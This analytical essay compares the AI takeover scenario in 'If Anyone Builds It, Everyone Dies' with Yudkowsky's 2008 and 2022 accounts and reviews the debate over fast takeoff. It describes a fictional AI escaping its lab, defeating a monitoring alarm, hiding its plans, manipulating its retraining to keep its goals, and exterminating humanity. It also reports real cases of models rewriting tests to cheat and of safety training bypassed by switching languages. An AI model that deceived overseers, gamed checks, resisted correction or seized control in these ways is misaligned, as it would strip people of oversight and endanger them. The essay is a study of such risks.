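By chapter 9, a shrinking human population keeps the world running alongside robots and other machines that Sable controls. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable comes to understand what each part of its own mind does, so it writes a more intelligent version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. The new version uses its greater intelligence to make another, and the process quickly leads to superintelligence.

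By then Sable has far more hardware than on its first night, but it still doesn't understand its own mind, which is the obstacle to recursive self-improvement (p. 135). Once it gains that understanding, it begins the self-improvement it had postponed.

The superintelligence regards nuclear reactors and the new robots as primitive. In about a week of experiments, many run in parallel, it develops a better version of the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins. The new version can build stronger and stiffer structures, which lead to machines "with the strength of diamond", as SuperSummary quotes from page 153. These machines copy themselves using common elements in the air.

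The machines may double in number every hour. At that rate, one gram of them would outweigh the Earth in less than four days, though energy and heat would stop them long before that. Heat is also the limit in the book. Fusion reactors spread until the planet can't shed their heat fast enough, and the superintelligence lets the oceans boil to cool them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would probably kill the remaining people on purpose. If it didn't, its industry would kill them by heating the planet, covering farmland with solar collectors or blocking the sunlight. Eventually the AI turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes, and sends the probes to other stars. Yudkowsky and Soares call the particular technologies speculative in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an answer on the companion site. They are more confident that a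 superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics, whichever machines it used.

All this comes after the struggle with humanity is over. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that nanotechnology contributes nothing to the takeover and that the intelligence explosion begins only when Sable controls the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares chose this order to show that their argument doesn't need self-improvement.

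### Why the authors told it this way

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they slowed the story down partly because a faster one would have felt less believable to readers, even though real events often come in bursts. They give the example of xAI, which won a contract from the US Department of Defense and launched a pornographic anime companion while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler. Few readers would have believed those events in a novel. A longer story also gave them room to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

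Yudkowsky and Soares think Galvanic could have got a superintelligence almost at once. If that is plausible, then page 135 can't be a firm prediction that an AI will be unable to improve itself without losing its goals. The direct leap and the long delay are compatible if the technical problem might turn out to be easy, or if Galvanic improved Sable without caring whether Sable's own preferences survived. Yudkowsky and Soares set their story in a world where the obstacle was real and lasted for three years.

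A more realistic story would also have been harder to follow. The authors imagine describing the present to somebody in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or listened to a radio. Social media would make no sense to that person without a long explanation of how the world had changed. They expect the real future to be just as strange, and call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They suggest that such a story could instead open with a breakthrough in lifelong learning or in learning from less data.

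The story has only one AI as smart as Sable because Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the most likely case. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, another answer on the site, they note that AlphaGo and ChatGPT each had practically no equal on release, even though other groups were working on similar systems. Their best guess is that AI will cross a threshold like the one that separates people from chimpanzees, and that one system will cross it first. Both examples somewhat favour this view, but competitors later caught up with ChatGPT, as they acknowledge, so an early lead has to last long enough for the AI to use it.

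Yudkowsky and Soares also had a practical reason for writing about a single AI, since several would have meant chapters on factions and their politics. They don't think having several AIs would change the outcome much. The book mentions an alternative with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until they could successfully turn on humanity.

Galvanic uses AI supervisors and honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that reveal whether an AI would take them. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a careless company would have made Sable's success look like a product of their own cynicism. They expect the most reckless companies to take fewer precautions than Galvanic, and think those companies matter most, because a superintelligence still gets built if three laboratories refuse and a fourth goes ahead.

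Galvanic continues despite warning signs, and the authors regard this as the moment when people could have prevented the disaster. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the company's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story". Galvanic could have connected fewer GPUs, or stopped until it understood how to align what it was making. A more cautious Galvanic would have delayed the escape until an even smarter AI managed it. The authors found such an AI harder to write about, which is another reason Sable stays relatively unintelligent for as long as possible.

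A later start might leave the world better prepared, but *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* doubts that it would by itself. It accepts that governments could improve computer security and supervise biological laboratories more closely, but expects a superintelligence to find some other way in. It therefore concludes that the realistic time to stop one is before anybody builds it. It doesn't offer the story as evidence for this. The story's aftermath would look different if governments used the extra years well.

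In the short coda to Part II, Yudkowsky and Soares present only the story's ending as a prediction. *Resources for Part II*, the site's introduction to these chapters, adds that a longer book would have explored several scenarios. A story made of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

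To explain how they can be sure of the ending, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a person playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Nobody can predict its moves, but, as they write on page 157, "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". But Stockfish normally starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and a good player can beat it if it starts without its queen. Sable starts with a stolen copy of itself on 2,000 GPUs, while humans own everything else. The comparison holds only if greater intelligence can make up for a handicap that large, and chapter 8 illustrates how it might.

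## What changed and what stayed the same

Yudkowsky told his takeover story in 2008 and 2022, and again with Soares in 2025. In the table below, the 2008 column combines his December debate posts with the protein example from his chapter on global risk. The 2022 column follows *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for expecting catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* starts with an AI already far more capable than people, so the entry on what sets off the growth in capability comes from Soares's 2022 essay about the sharp left turn.

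| Question | 2008 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What system does the story start from? | A program written by a small team, perhaps on a desktop computer | A neural network trained on GPUs | A language model built by a large company and run on 200,000 GPUs |
| What sets off the growth? | The AI rewrites itself | The AI gains a general skill at reasoning, with or without self-improvement | A new training method and a great deal of hardware; the AI rewrites itself only at the end |
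| How long does it take? | Weeks or hours from a critical point, after years of ordinary development | No figure for the growth; everyone dies within the same second | A night, then three years, then a quick ascent and a week of experiments |
| How many AIs matter? | One | One at first; five other developers catch up within two years | One |
| What warning do people get? | Possibly none, if the project stays secret | Some from weaker AIs, but many problems appear only later | Signs that the company overrides; Sable's plan stays hidden |
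| How does the AI gain physical power? | Ordered proteins, then nanotechnology | Ordered proteins, then nanotechnology | People, then robots, then nanotechnology |
| How does it end? | An AI with the wrong goals permanently in charge | Extinction in a moment | Extinction after years of decline |

### Hardware that only a large company can afford

In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, a few programmers with modest hardware could write the dangerous AI by hand, because he thought the main obstacle was finding a good idea. In "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the AI is a trained network, and training one takes so much computing power that only a rich organisation can do it.

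Even one night of Sable's thinking is expensive. An appendix to the book, quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, puts the price of an H100, a common AI chip in mid-2025, at about $30,000. At that price, 200,000 of them cost $6 billion. Renting is cheaper: *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity* assumes $2 to $4 per GPU-hour and estimates that Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis for about $3 million. But the whole night uses 3.2 million GPU-hours (sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs), which would cost $6.4 million to $12.8 million at those rates.

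Sable also loses computing power when it escapes, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 example gains it. That AI starts on a thousand processors and gets 10,000 times as much computing power by spreading across the Internet. Sable has 200,000 GPUs inside Galvanic and about 2,000 after it escapes. Breaking into ordinary computers would hardly make up for this, because according to the same appendix AI chips are tens to thousands of times better at AI work. An AI like Sable therefore has to get its chips from whoever owns the data centres. Sable eventually gets to use every GPU in the world, but only because people need them to treat the sick.

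The need for data centres also makes a different remedy possible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" and the algorithms keep improving. He argued that if the strongest developers held back, they would only postpone the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He looked instead for a "pivotal act", one large task an aligned AI could carry out to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. His example was burning all GPUs, which he did not recommend but chose as a mild exaggeration of what would be needed.

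The book's treaty is the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky had mentioned as an exception. It would put inspectors in charge of any cluster of more than eight top chips (about $240,000 worth of H100s). Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a data centre but could not check every desktop computer, so such a treaty could not have stopped the AI that he imagined in 2008.

### Self-improvement moves to the end

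The AI of 2008 rewrites itself, becomes far more intelligent than everyone else and then takes over. Sable takes over first. The list of 2022 falls between the two, because it treats self-improvement as one of several ways to become dangerous. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave five examples of an AI so capable that a mistake in its goals would be fatal:

- It can build nanomachines, and its makers have allowed it to.
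- It can build nanomachines, get onto the Internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients.
- It can get onto the Internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.
- It can treat people as machinery to be manipulated, and has some way of communicating with them.
- It can improve itself until it is able to order nanomachines or manipulate people in these ways.

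Only two of the five methods Yudkowsky listed three years before the book involve making a smarter AI. Another is manipulating people, which is Sable's main method for most of the book.

Because of the new order, the story depends on different assumptions. The 2008 version fails if an AI gets poor returns from improving itself, because the AI then never becomes overwhelmingly intelligent. The book's version still works with poor returns until chapter 9, but it needs an AI only moderately smarter than people to stay hidden for three years while it runs many schemes, releases a new disease and manages the consequences without a fatal mistake. The book replaces one enormous assumption, after which the old story needed little detail, with many smaller ones that experts in biology or computer security can examine one at a time.

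Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable has other options if one scheme fails. That answer works better for any single step than for the secrecy, because if people trace one scheme back to Sable, they could discover the rest.

### An AI that can't align its successor

In the 2008 posts, the AI learns how to keep its goals fixed only partway through improving itself, after they have already drifted. Sable understands this problem beforehand and puts off improving itself.

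One reader of the December 2008 posts anticipated this quite closely. He expected an AI's mind to consist mostly of learned numbers and connections and only a little code, and thought the AI might never understand such a network well enough to improve it. He added that the AI could still build a better AI from scratch, but would then face the question of whether its descendant was friendly. Another reader replied that an AI able to write a better AI can do so whether or not it calls the result "self", but conceded that it might be harder to give the same goals to a program written from scratch.

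Yudkowsky raised the difficulty in September 2021, in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely reach superintelligence if he had access to his own source code and could experiment on copies of himself. He added, in half a sentence, that von Neumann might be more cautious if he worried about damaging his own goals. In the book, that worry delays the intelligence explosion for three years.

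Both the 2008 posts and the book assume that an AI wants its successor to share its goals. The posts used this assumption to explain why an AI would lock in its goals as soon as it could, while the book uses it to explain why an AI refuses to rewrite itself until it can preserve them. A hand-written program might soon be able to do this, but a trained network may find its own workings as hard to understand as its makers do.

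The delay also requires Sable to care a lot about keeping its current goals. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, an answer on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the tendencies that training gave it: to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem, and never to waste a scarce resource. They call these the seeds of its strange preferences. Similar training would probably produce tendencies this general in a smarter successor too. Sable therefore has reason to wait only if it also has more specific preferences that retraining could destroy, or if it can't tell which of its preferences would survive.

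### Goals that nobody chose

In all three versions the AI ends up with goals its makers didn't intend, but for different reasons. In 2008 Yudkowsky blamed drift during self-improvement. By 2022 he was worried about the limits of training, because developers can only correct an AI safely while it is too weak to kill them. The good behaviour it learns during that period has to carry over to situations where a mistake would be fatal.

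In Collier's summary of MIRI's early view, the makers' values are warped beyond recognition during FOOM. She adds that this basic story, told mostly between 2005 and 2008, is roughly the first two-thirds of the book. She is right about the outcome, but in the book Sable has the wrong preferences before it redesigns anything. A company that banned self-improvement would have avoided the cause Yudkowsky described in 2008 but still ended up with Sable.

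### One large mind instead of many researchers

The book's parallel scaling closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that one enormous mind could outdo a thousand scientists who have to share their knowledge in words. In the passage that AI in Context quotes, Sable's 200,000 GPUs share memories directly, which the passage also contrasts with a crowd that has to talk.

Both passages also explain why more hardware would make an AI smarter instead of just letting it do more work. In 2008 Yudkowsky drew on the human brain, which is about three times as large as that of a typical primate our size. This modest increase brought a large gain in intelligence because the brain's design improved as well. He inferred that enlarging a parallel brain can bring worthwhile gains in intelligence, provided that the software improves enough to use the added hardware. In the book, that improvement is Galvanic's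 new training method, which lets extra machines form one larger mind instead of only running more copies of a model.

In 2008, however, this was a claim about minds in general, and Yudkowsky tried to support it with evidence that Hanson or anyone else could dispute. In the book it is a premise of the plot, true of one invented machine because Galvanic's scientists have found a "parallel scaling law". A critic can only argue that no real company will discover such a law, or that the first version of it will work badly.

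The comparison between human and AI minds has also become less extreme. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared a hundred humans with one mind whose brain was fifty times human size. Sable is more like a crowd with perfect communication, since it follows thousands of lines of thought at once and pools the results. This is closer to existing AI, because companies already run many copies of a model side by side and would only have to connect them better.

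The takeover may not need a shared mind, since the plot also works with the separate copies in the AI in Context film. Copies of one network have the same weights and so probably much the same goals, so they have a reason to cooperate even if they have to communicate in words. In 2008 Yudkowsky attached little importance to this advantage. Parallel scaling matters most on the first night, because it helps explain how Sable becomes so much more capable than Galvanic expects.

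### Secrecy and dependence take the place of speed

An AI that surpasses everyone within weeks has little need to worry about rivals, but three years gives competitors time to catch up. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and several times he imagined Facebook's AI laboratory destroying it after only six months. If he was right, Sable would have at least five rivals of its own strength before it rewrote itself. It therefore has to sabotage other companies, and the disease has to kill many of their researchers. *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity* still calls it odd that no other AI does anything meaningful, given how long Sable's own ability stays the same.

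Sable, the slower AI, also needs many more people. The AI in the 2022 story only had to bribe or persuade one person, who didn't know who was behind the request, to mix proteins in a beaker. Sable can't design nanomachines until the end, so it depends on human industry for three years. People were bystanders in the earlier stories, but in this one they hand over their computers and then their jobs.

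The Sable story partly answers a complaint from 2008, when a reader wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar and think, with hardly any input, and then take over the world. Sable spends three years acting in the world and learning from it, and even as a superintelligence it needs a week of experiments. However, more people could give away Sable's plan, since thousands of freelancers, followers and lobbyists each know a little about it, while the stranger with a beaker in the earlier story knows almost nothing.

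### Warnings that people see

In the 2008 story, the world might get no warning because it might not know the project existed. By September 2021 Yudkowsky was describing a warning that people would see and misread. He told Tallinn that a young AI might plot openly because it had realized it would gain from taking over but not that it should hide this. He thought such a period was more likely than not. Once the AI understood how its operators reacted, the open plotting would stop. He expected the operators to be relieved and to credit their latest safety training.

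Galvanic has half a dozen techniques for keeping its AIs from escaping, all tested on earlier models. During the night, Sable thinks so much about how to think that its thoughts end up in something like a different language, and the technique that should raise an alarm fails. Yudkowsky had predicted this general pattern in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that some problems don't show up in weaker AIs and others come back after a first fix seems to have worked.

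*Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares also briefly imagine a company that takes the signs seriously. The company alerts the government, and officials argue about whether to have the AI build a smarter one before other countries do. The cautious side may win, but eventually foreign spies steal a copy and more reckless people run it. In the 2008 story, finding the secret project in time could have saved the world. In this scenario people do find out, but that helps only if every government that could run such an AI agrees not to.

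Once Sable has a plan, it hides the plan as carefully as the AIs in the earlier stories did. Tallinn had suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI might take over in slow motion because, like AlphaGo, it would try to maximise its chance of winning and not its speed. Yudkowsky agreed that it would wait, but expected it to do nothing openly hostile while its chance of success rose from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9999, after which everybody would die within seconds. Sable is just as patient, but it has to weaken humanity while it waits, so people experience the wait as a pandemic.

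### Which interval counts as the takeoff

The size of the change from weeks to three years, which looks like the largest in the table, depends on which period is counted as the takeoff. The takeoff lasts about three years if it runs from when Galvanic finishes training Sable until superintelligence. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" of 2008 covered only the time in which an AI's ability would rise sharply. For most of the three years, Sable's own mind improves little while it collects money, helpers and machines.

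Sable's ability rises steeply only twice. On the first night it spends sixteen hours learning to think better. Three years later it rewrites itself several times in quick succession, and about a week of experiments follows. If the rewriting also takes a week, the two fast episodes last about fifteen days in total, or 1.3 per cent of the three years. The book's takeoff is therefore about as fast as the 2008 forecast if only the periods of steepest growth are counted.

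The definition of a takeoff includes pauses, which favours three years if Sable is still near human level on the first morning. But by then it could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to do for more than a century and a half. Anyone who thinks this already puts Sable far beyond humans would say the takeoff lasted sixteen hours. However, Sable is still not clever enough to redesign itself or do without human industry, which is a better reason to count the time that follows. Three years is therefore the more natural answer for the passage as a whole, even though Sable spends very little of that time becoming smarter.

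Nobody in the story knows that Sable is an enemy, so its three years give researchers and governments no more of a chance to stop it than a few weeks would have. Their time to respond is before the first night, when Galvanic and its competitors are training weaker models in plain view. The earlier story also has such a period. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected it to last years too, but in a small project that the world might know nothing about.

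The authors haven't given up the fast version either. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that the story could have skipped chapter 8, which would make it about as long as Yudkowsky predicted in 2008. The same expectation appears in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a post written between 2008 and the book that makes a simpler case than the 2022 list. Its first reason is that AI able to do science will probably vastly outperform human intelligence, either immediately or very quickly.

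### Comparing a forecast with an illustration

Yudkowsky made a forecast in 2008, but the 2025 story he wrote with Soares is an illustration, so several entries in the table can't be meaningfully compared. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the setting and pace to make the story easier to write and follow, so readers can't infer what they expect from the 200,000 GPUs or the three years.

In the 2008 column, "weeks or hours" was a forecast, but the proteins the AI orders, in 2008 and again in 2022, were an example of what a very intelligent AI might do. The three entries on physical power are therefore all illustrations, and comparing them is fair. In the first two, the AI needs nanotechnology to defeat humanity, while Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the book that it could win without any.

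The story is an illustration, so Yudkowsky and Soares may not expect events to go this way, but they do say that events could. If biologists showed that no AI of Sable's intelligence could design a disease like the one in the story, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to find Sable another weapon or go back to a faster and smarter AI.

The clearest evidence of a change of mind is in the futures Yudkowsky and Soares rule out, not in their plots. In December 2008, Yudkowsky ruled out a future in which programmers smoothly improve an AI past human level without an intelligence explosion. On the companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares now present a very similar future as one possible opening, in which no breakthrough ever comes. In 2021, Yudkowsky had already allowed for many companies advancing together, so this change came before the book.

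Yudkowsky and Soares have similarly loosened their use of the chimpanzee comparison. In 2008 Yudkowsky took it as weak evidence that a few final changes can make a mind far more powerful. In a footnote to their answer about the single AI, they say they care about how large the gap between human and chimpanzee society became, and are not claiming a sharp break in primate evolution. That gap grew slowly at first and then quickly. They still think AI will probably cross a similar gap, but add that there may be no such gap for machines.

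The authors invite anyone who finds their story unconvincing to write an equally detailed one that ends well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful but can't settle the disagreement, because readers have to judge the arguments of Part I before they can decide which story is unrealistic.

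## Whether the book's story still depends on a sudden jump

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* soon disagreed about whether Yudkowsky and Soares had really given up the fast takeoff of the earlier stories. They often confused two questions. The first is whether Sable is far more capable than Galvanic's earlier models. The second is whether the argument the story illustrates, that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, would still hold if each model were only slightly stronger than the last. Writers can put a jump into a story because it is convenient, so answering the first question doesn't settle the second.

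### How new Sable's abilities are

Scott Alexander called parallel scaling, a technique invented for the story, a "deus ex machina". He had worked with the team behind *AI 2027*, in which AIs gradually become misaligned and companies hand them the economy because it makes business sense. He thought parallel scaling pushed the plot away from such stories and towards MIRI's, in which one AI turns from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like parallel scaling, they should have defended it, because it is their real disagreement with more moderate people. Otherwise, he saw no reason to include it except to rig the result.

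Yudkowsky and Soares's published reasons for the setup are mostly about making the story easy to write and follow, so they don't answer this objection. But Alexander's two options leave out a third, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares may expect some large advance without knowing which, and use parallel scaling as a placeholder. That would justify the choice of technique, but they would still have to explain why the advance arrives at nearly full strength in a single model.

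Alexander suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares really do imagine an AI becoming dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. He said he didn't understand why, and referred his readers to Soares's essay on the sharp left turn.

Clara Collier made a similar charge in a LessWrong comment, writing that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape and carry out a plan to take over the world. One commenter replied that Sable, like earlier models, looks at a problem and tries solutions until one works. Claude models had already rewritten tests to cheat at programming, and OpenAI's o3 had rewritten an evaluation that was accidentally impossible to pass. If an AI with this tendency gets far more computing power for thinking, it will naturally find ways around its safeguards too.

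Another commenter found several mistakes in Collier's description of the night. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable's thoughts are not really unprecedented, because people had caught models thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Earlier versions of Sable probably had the same idea but weren't clever enough to act on it. Collier had also written that Sable develops its wordless reasoning during the night, but Galvanic's engineers had built Sable to reason in vectors from the start.

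Collier had named only parallel scaling as the advance behind Sable, but the same commenter counted three and considered that number normal. Companies often combine several new methods in one large training run, and someone describing the differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5 could probably list about three advances of similar importance.

These replies answer the part of the charge about Sable's desires, but they are less convincing about its abilities, because three advances arriving together make a larger jump than one would. The commenter partly accepted this, expecting reality to be somewhat smoother than the story, which they placed at around the 80th percentile of strangeness given current trends.

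According to a further reply, Collier's mistake about vectors hardly weakens her argument. Sable develops a new way of thinking during the night, which makes it more capable and gets it past an alarm. In a story with more gradual progress, the two might not have happened together. But monitoring can also fail without any leap in ability. An update might scramble an AI's reasoning without making it any smarter. Galvanic might relax its controls as an experiment, see good behaviour from an AI that knows about the experiment, and leave them relaxed. Or an AI might start using sarcasm while its overseer keeps taking every word literally. All of these could happen during gradual progress, though a company is more likely to notice if it loses safeguards one at a time than if it loses several in a night.

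Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, says Yudkowsky and Soares based Sable's sixteen-hour run on o3's run at ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. They started that part of the book just after o3 took the test, and chose the Riemann Hypothesis as a guess at a future equivalent. Bensinger thinks AI regularly advances by steps of this size, which look fairly smooth when many are plotted together. He calls the whole scenario a soft takeoff because Sable then gets stuck at around human level.

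Bensinger may be right about the graph, but Galvanic's staff deal with one model at a time. They validated their safeguards on earlier models, so the step that matters to them is the one from the last of those models to Sable. That step is large enough that Sable can think its way past an alarm and prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The story therefore still has a sudden jump in ability, though not in what the AI wants, followed by a long plateau.

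### A version without the invented features

The film by AI in Context partly tests Alexander's objection, because its AI takes over without any of the three special features of the book's Sable. The film also changes two parts of the plot that depend on the first night. Its Sable doesn't develop a new way of thinking that defeats the alarm, and it retrains itself directly instead of manipulating Galvanic's next round of training to strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep.

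The film answers the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares had to invent a technology, but the plot may still need a sudden jump. An AI that retrains itself may change a lot quickly, and retraining is a mild form of the self-improvement that Yudkowsky and Soares kept out of their story until the end. The film-makers replaced a jump that came mainly from human engineers with one that comes partly from the AI.

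A stricter test would be a story about an AI only slightly better than its predecessor, at a company whose staff had spent months studying that predecessor. The earlier model would have had nearly the same thoughts and perhaps made a clumsy attempt to escape. The writer would have to explain why the staff learned too little from it to stop the next one. Careless managers or pressure from competitors would be believable reasons, but the disaster would then depend on what people chose to do. Collier sees this as the big difference between the book and *AI 2027*, where humanity fails for plausible human reasons, not because success was impossible.

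### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed, but that their conclusion doesn't require this. It is enough for AIs to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Garrett Baker quoted the passage on LessWrong, under a link to Collier's review.

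Yudkowsky and Soares use the possibility of a threshold only to argue for acting early. As an analogy, they note that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the journey, so anyone who waited for the halfway point before paying attention would have had almost no time left.

In the same discussion, the LessWrong user Vaniver suggested a reason Yudkowsky and Soares no longer need an explosion. Twenty years ago, anyone predicting superhuman AI had to assume enormous further progress, and now the remaining distance is much shorter. This explains how AI could become superintelligent without an explosion. But in the old argument, the explosion also left people no time to learn from their mistakes. If AI improves slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares need a different reason to think that people won't learn enough.

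Collier originally missed this distinction. In the wording Vaniver quoted from her review, she complained that the book barely explains the intelligence explosion, although it is "load-bearing for everything that follows". Max Harms of MIRI disputed this in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, using a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. The summary says that superintelligence is possible, AI minds are alien and poorly understood, training can't reliably make them kind, and almost any AI will want power. None of these claims is about speed. Harms said he learned from the book that the core argument works without FOOM, though he and Yudkowsky both consider FOOM at least somewhat likely.

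Collier replied that she should have been more careful. Her drafts had tried to distinguish between FOOM, fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion and a radical discontinuity, but she had then chosen the most extreme wording, which she now called "not accurate". She still maintained that the story makes no sense unless the first AI with general human-level ability differs radically from earlier systems.

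The published review has changed accordingly. Collier now writes about "fast takeoff", by which she means rapid and sharp progress from below human level to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. She calls it a key part of earlier versions of MIRI's story, and reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her essay, denied that his arguments depend on it. She disagrees, and still writes that fast takeoff plays a major role in chapters 7 to 9. That is defensible if she means Sable's first night, but Sable's final ascent comes only after humanity has lost.

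Her remaining objection is to the book's certainty. She would accept a book arguing that superintelligence brings an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that no present plan can work and that everybody will die. She thinks gradual progress is a strong reason to believe that people might survive. She and Harms agree more than their exchange suggests, because neither thinks the danger depends on a sudden jump. Their disagreement is about whether a jump is needed to make extinction nearly certain.

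Collier argues that progress has been gradual, pointing out that language models have followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but AI has already spent plenty of time between the two.

*The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's case, still contains a narrower version of MIRI's earlier expectation of a sudden jump. It argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many GPUs. AI could take years to cross most of the human range and still pass the top of it quickly. The slow progress so far has given researchers useful practice, but it doesn't guarantee that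 progress will stay slow.

### Only one try

In chapter 10, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." This is now the most important claim in the dispute, because the book's story relies on it where the early stories relied on speed.

The reasoning starts from the difference between AIs that could take over the world and AIs that couldn't. Researchers can make mistakes with the weaker kind, study what went wrong and try again. However long they do this, there will be a first AI strong enough to take over. If its goals are wrong, it will take over, and nobody will be able to correct the error. Researchers must therefore align that AI using only what they have learned from weaker ones, even though the weaker ones, unlike it, couldn't get what they wanted by force.

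Bensinger illustrates why small steps don't remove the problem with the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. If a coup takes 1,000 soldiers, the general still goes from too few to enough in a single day. His good behaviour up to then may show that he is loyal, or only that he knows he has too few soldiers. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and alter it until the general stopped asking himself whether a coup would succeed yet, that change would have to last once a coup could succeed.

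Harms makes a related point with the example of an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and much useful knowledge, but they still get only one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms uses the example to correct Collier's claim that Yudkowsky considers all present research irrelevant. According to Harms, Yudkowsky thinks the research is insufficient.

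Both comparisons show that slow progress and a single decisive test are compatible. Collier is wrong, or at least too brief, when she writes in her review that continuous progress implies "more than one shot at the goal". Harms tried to state her idea more carefully, suggesting that weaker AIs might be like the easy opponents early in a video game, on whom a player practises before facing the hardest one. He agreed that such practice would help, but said the attempts would be at an easier goal.

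But having only one attempt doesn't mean it will fail. Engineers sometimes succeed the first time when their earlier tests resemble the real thing closely enough. Much depends on how closely the last harmless AI resembles the first dangerous one, and gradual progress makes them more alike. The general's loyalty when he has 999 soldiers is better evidence of what he will do the next day than his loyalty when he had ten, but it is still imperfect evidence because he may have been waiting.

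Collier also objects to the definition behind the argument. Harms had written that the "it" in the title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, which leaves open how intelligent such an AI has to be. Collier thinks there is a very wide range in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't overthrow humanity alone. What happens in that range depends on how people respond and on the other AIs they have to help them, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which a takeover becomes possible.

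If the range is wide, some AI may also misjudge its chances and try to take over too early, as the general might move with 700 soldiers and lose. Harms accepts that a failed attempt by a weaker AI could provide useful information, though not experience with an AI strong enough to win. It could also change politics in ways that years of laboratory tests had not. But a failed attempt helps only if people react, and Harms says developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs without changing course.

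Collier found another hidden assumption in the vocabulary of the Sable story. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast an AI's "deep capabilities" with the "shallow tricks" that hold it back, which implies that the tricks must eventually fail. She called this a decision about how to use adjectives, because whether an AI can get round a safeguard depends on the AI and the safeguard.

One commenter answered with the book's examples of failed safeguards. Companies had trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get them by asking in Portuguese. The training had suppressed the English answers without removing the knowledge. The commenter thought that after a long series of such surprises, it was natural to expect safeguards to fail on the next model too.

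Collier considered this a better argument than the one in the book, but replied that safeguards have also often worked, which the record supports. A list of failures shows that developers make mistakes, but estimating how often they do requires counting the successes too. Even a good success rate might not be reassuring, though, if a single failure at the wrong moment kills everyone.

Gradual progress can make each new AI model much safer while barely lowering the overall chance of a takeover, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sudden jump produces one AI able to take over, with a 50 per cent chance of having goals that make it do so. Now suppose instead that progress is gradual, and the chance is only 2 per cent for each new model because it closely resembles the last. If companies build thirty models that are all able to take over, and their chances are independent, the probability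 that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent. The case for gradual progress therefore depends on what people and their AIs do between the steps, such as whether the models with good goals can help people catch a bad one, or whether what researchers learn from each model keeps lowering the risk for the next.

### Several AIs instead of one

A commenter under Harms's post rejected the idea of a decisive AI, arguing that there will be no special moment when somebody builds "it". The commenter said that companies will deploy AI in waves that gradually take over more of what people do, and that people can correct their course throughout. Someone else replied that the well-aligned systems would still have to compete successfully against the others, even after people had become too slow to supervise any of them.

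The first commenter is right that the one-try argument is easiest to state for a single AI. But humans could also permanently lose control without any one AI gaining it, much as a company can become so dependent on its suppliers that it can no longer refuse their terms. Harms adds that even a very fast takeoff could involve several AIs rising together, as they do in his 2016 novel *Crystal Society*. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes the online supplement, in which Yudkowsky and Soares call the number of comparable AIs "a hard call".

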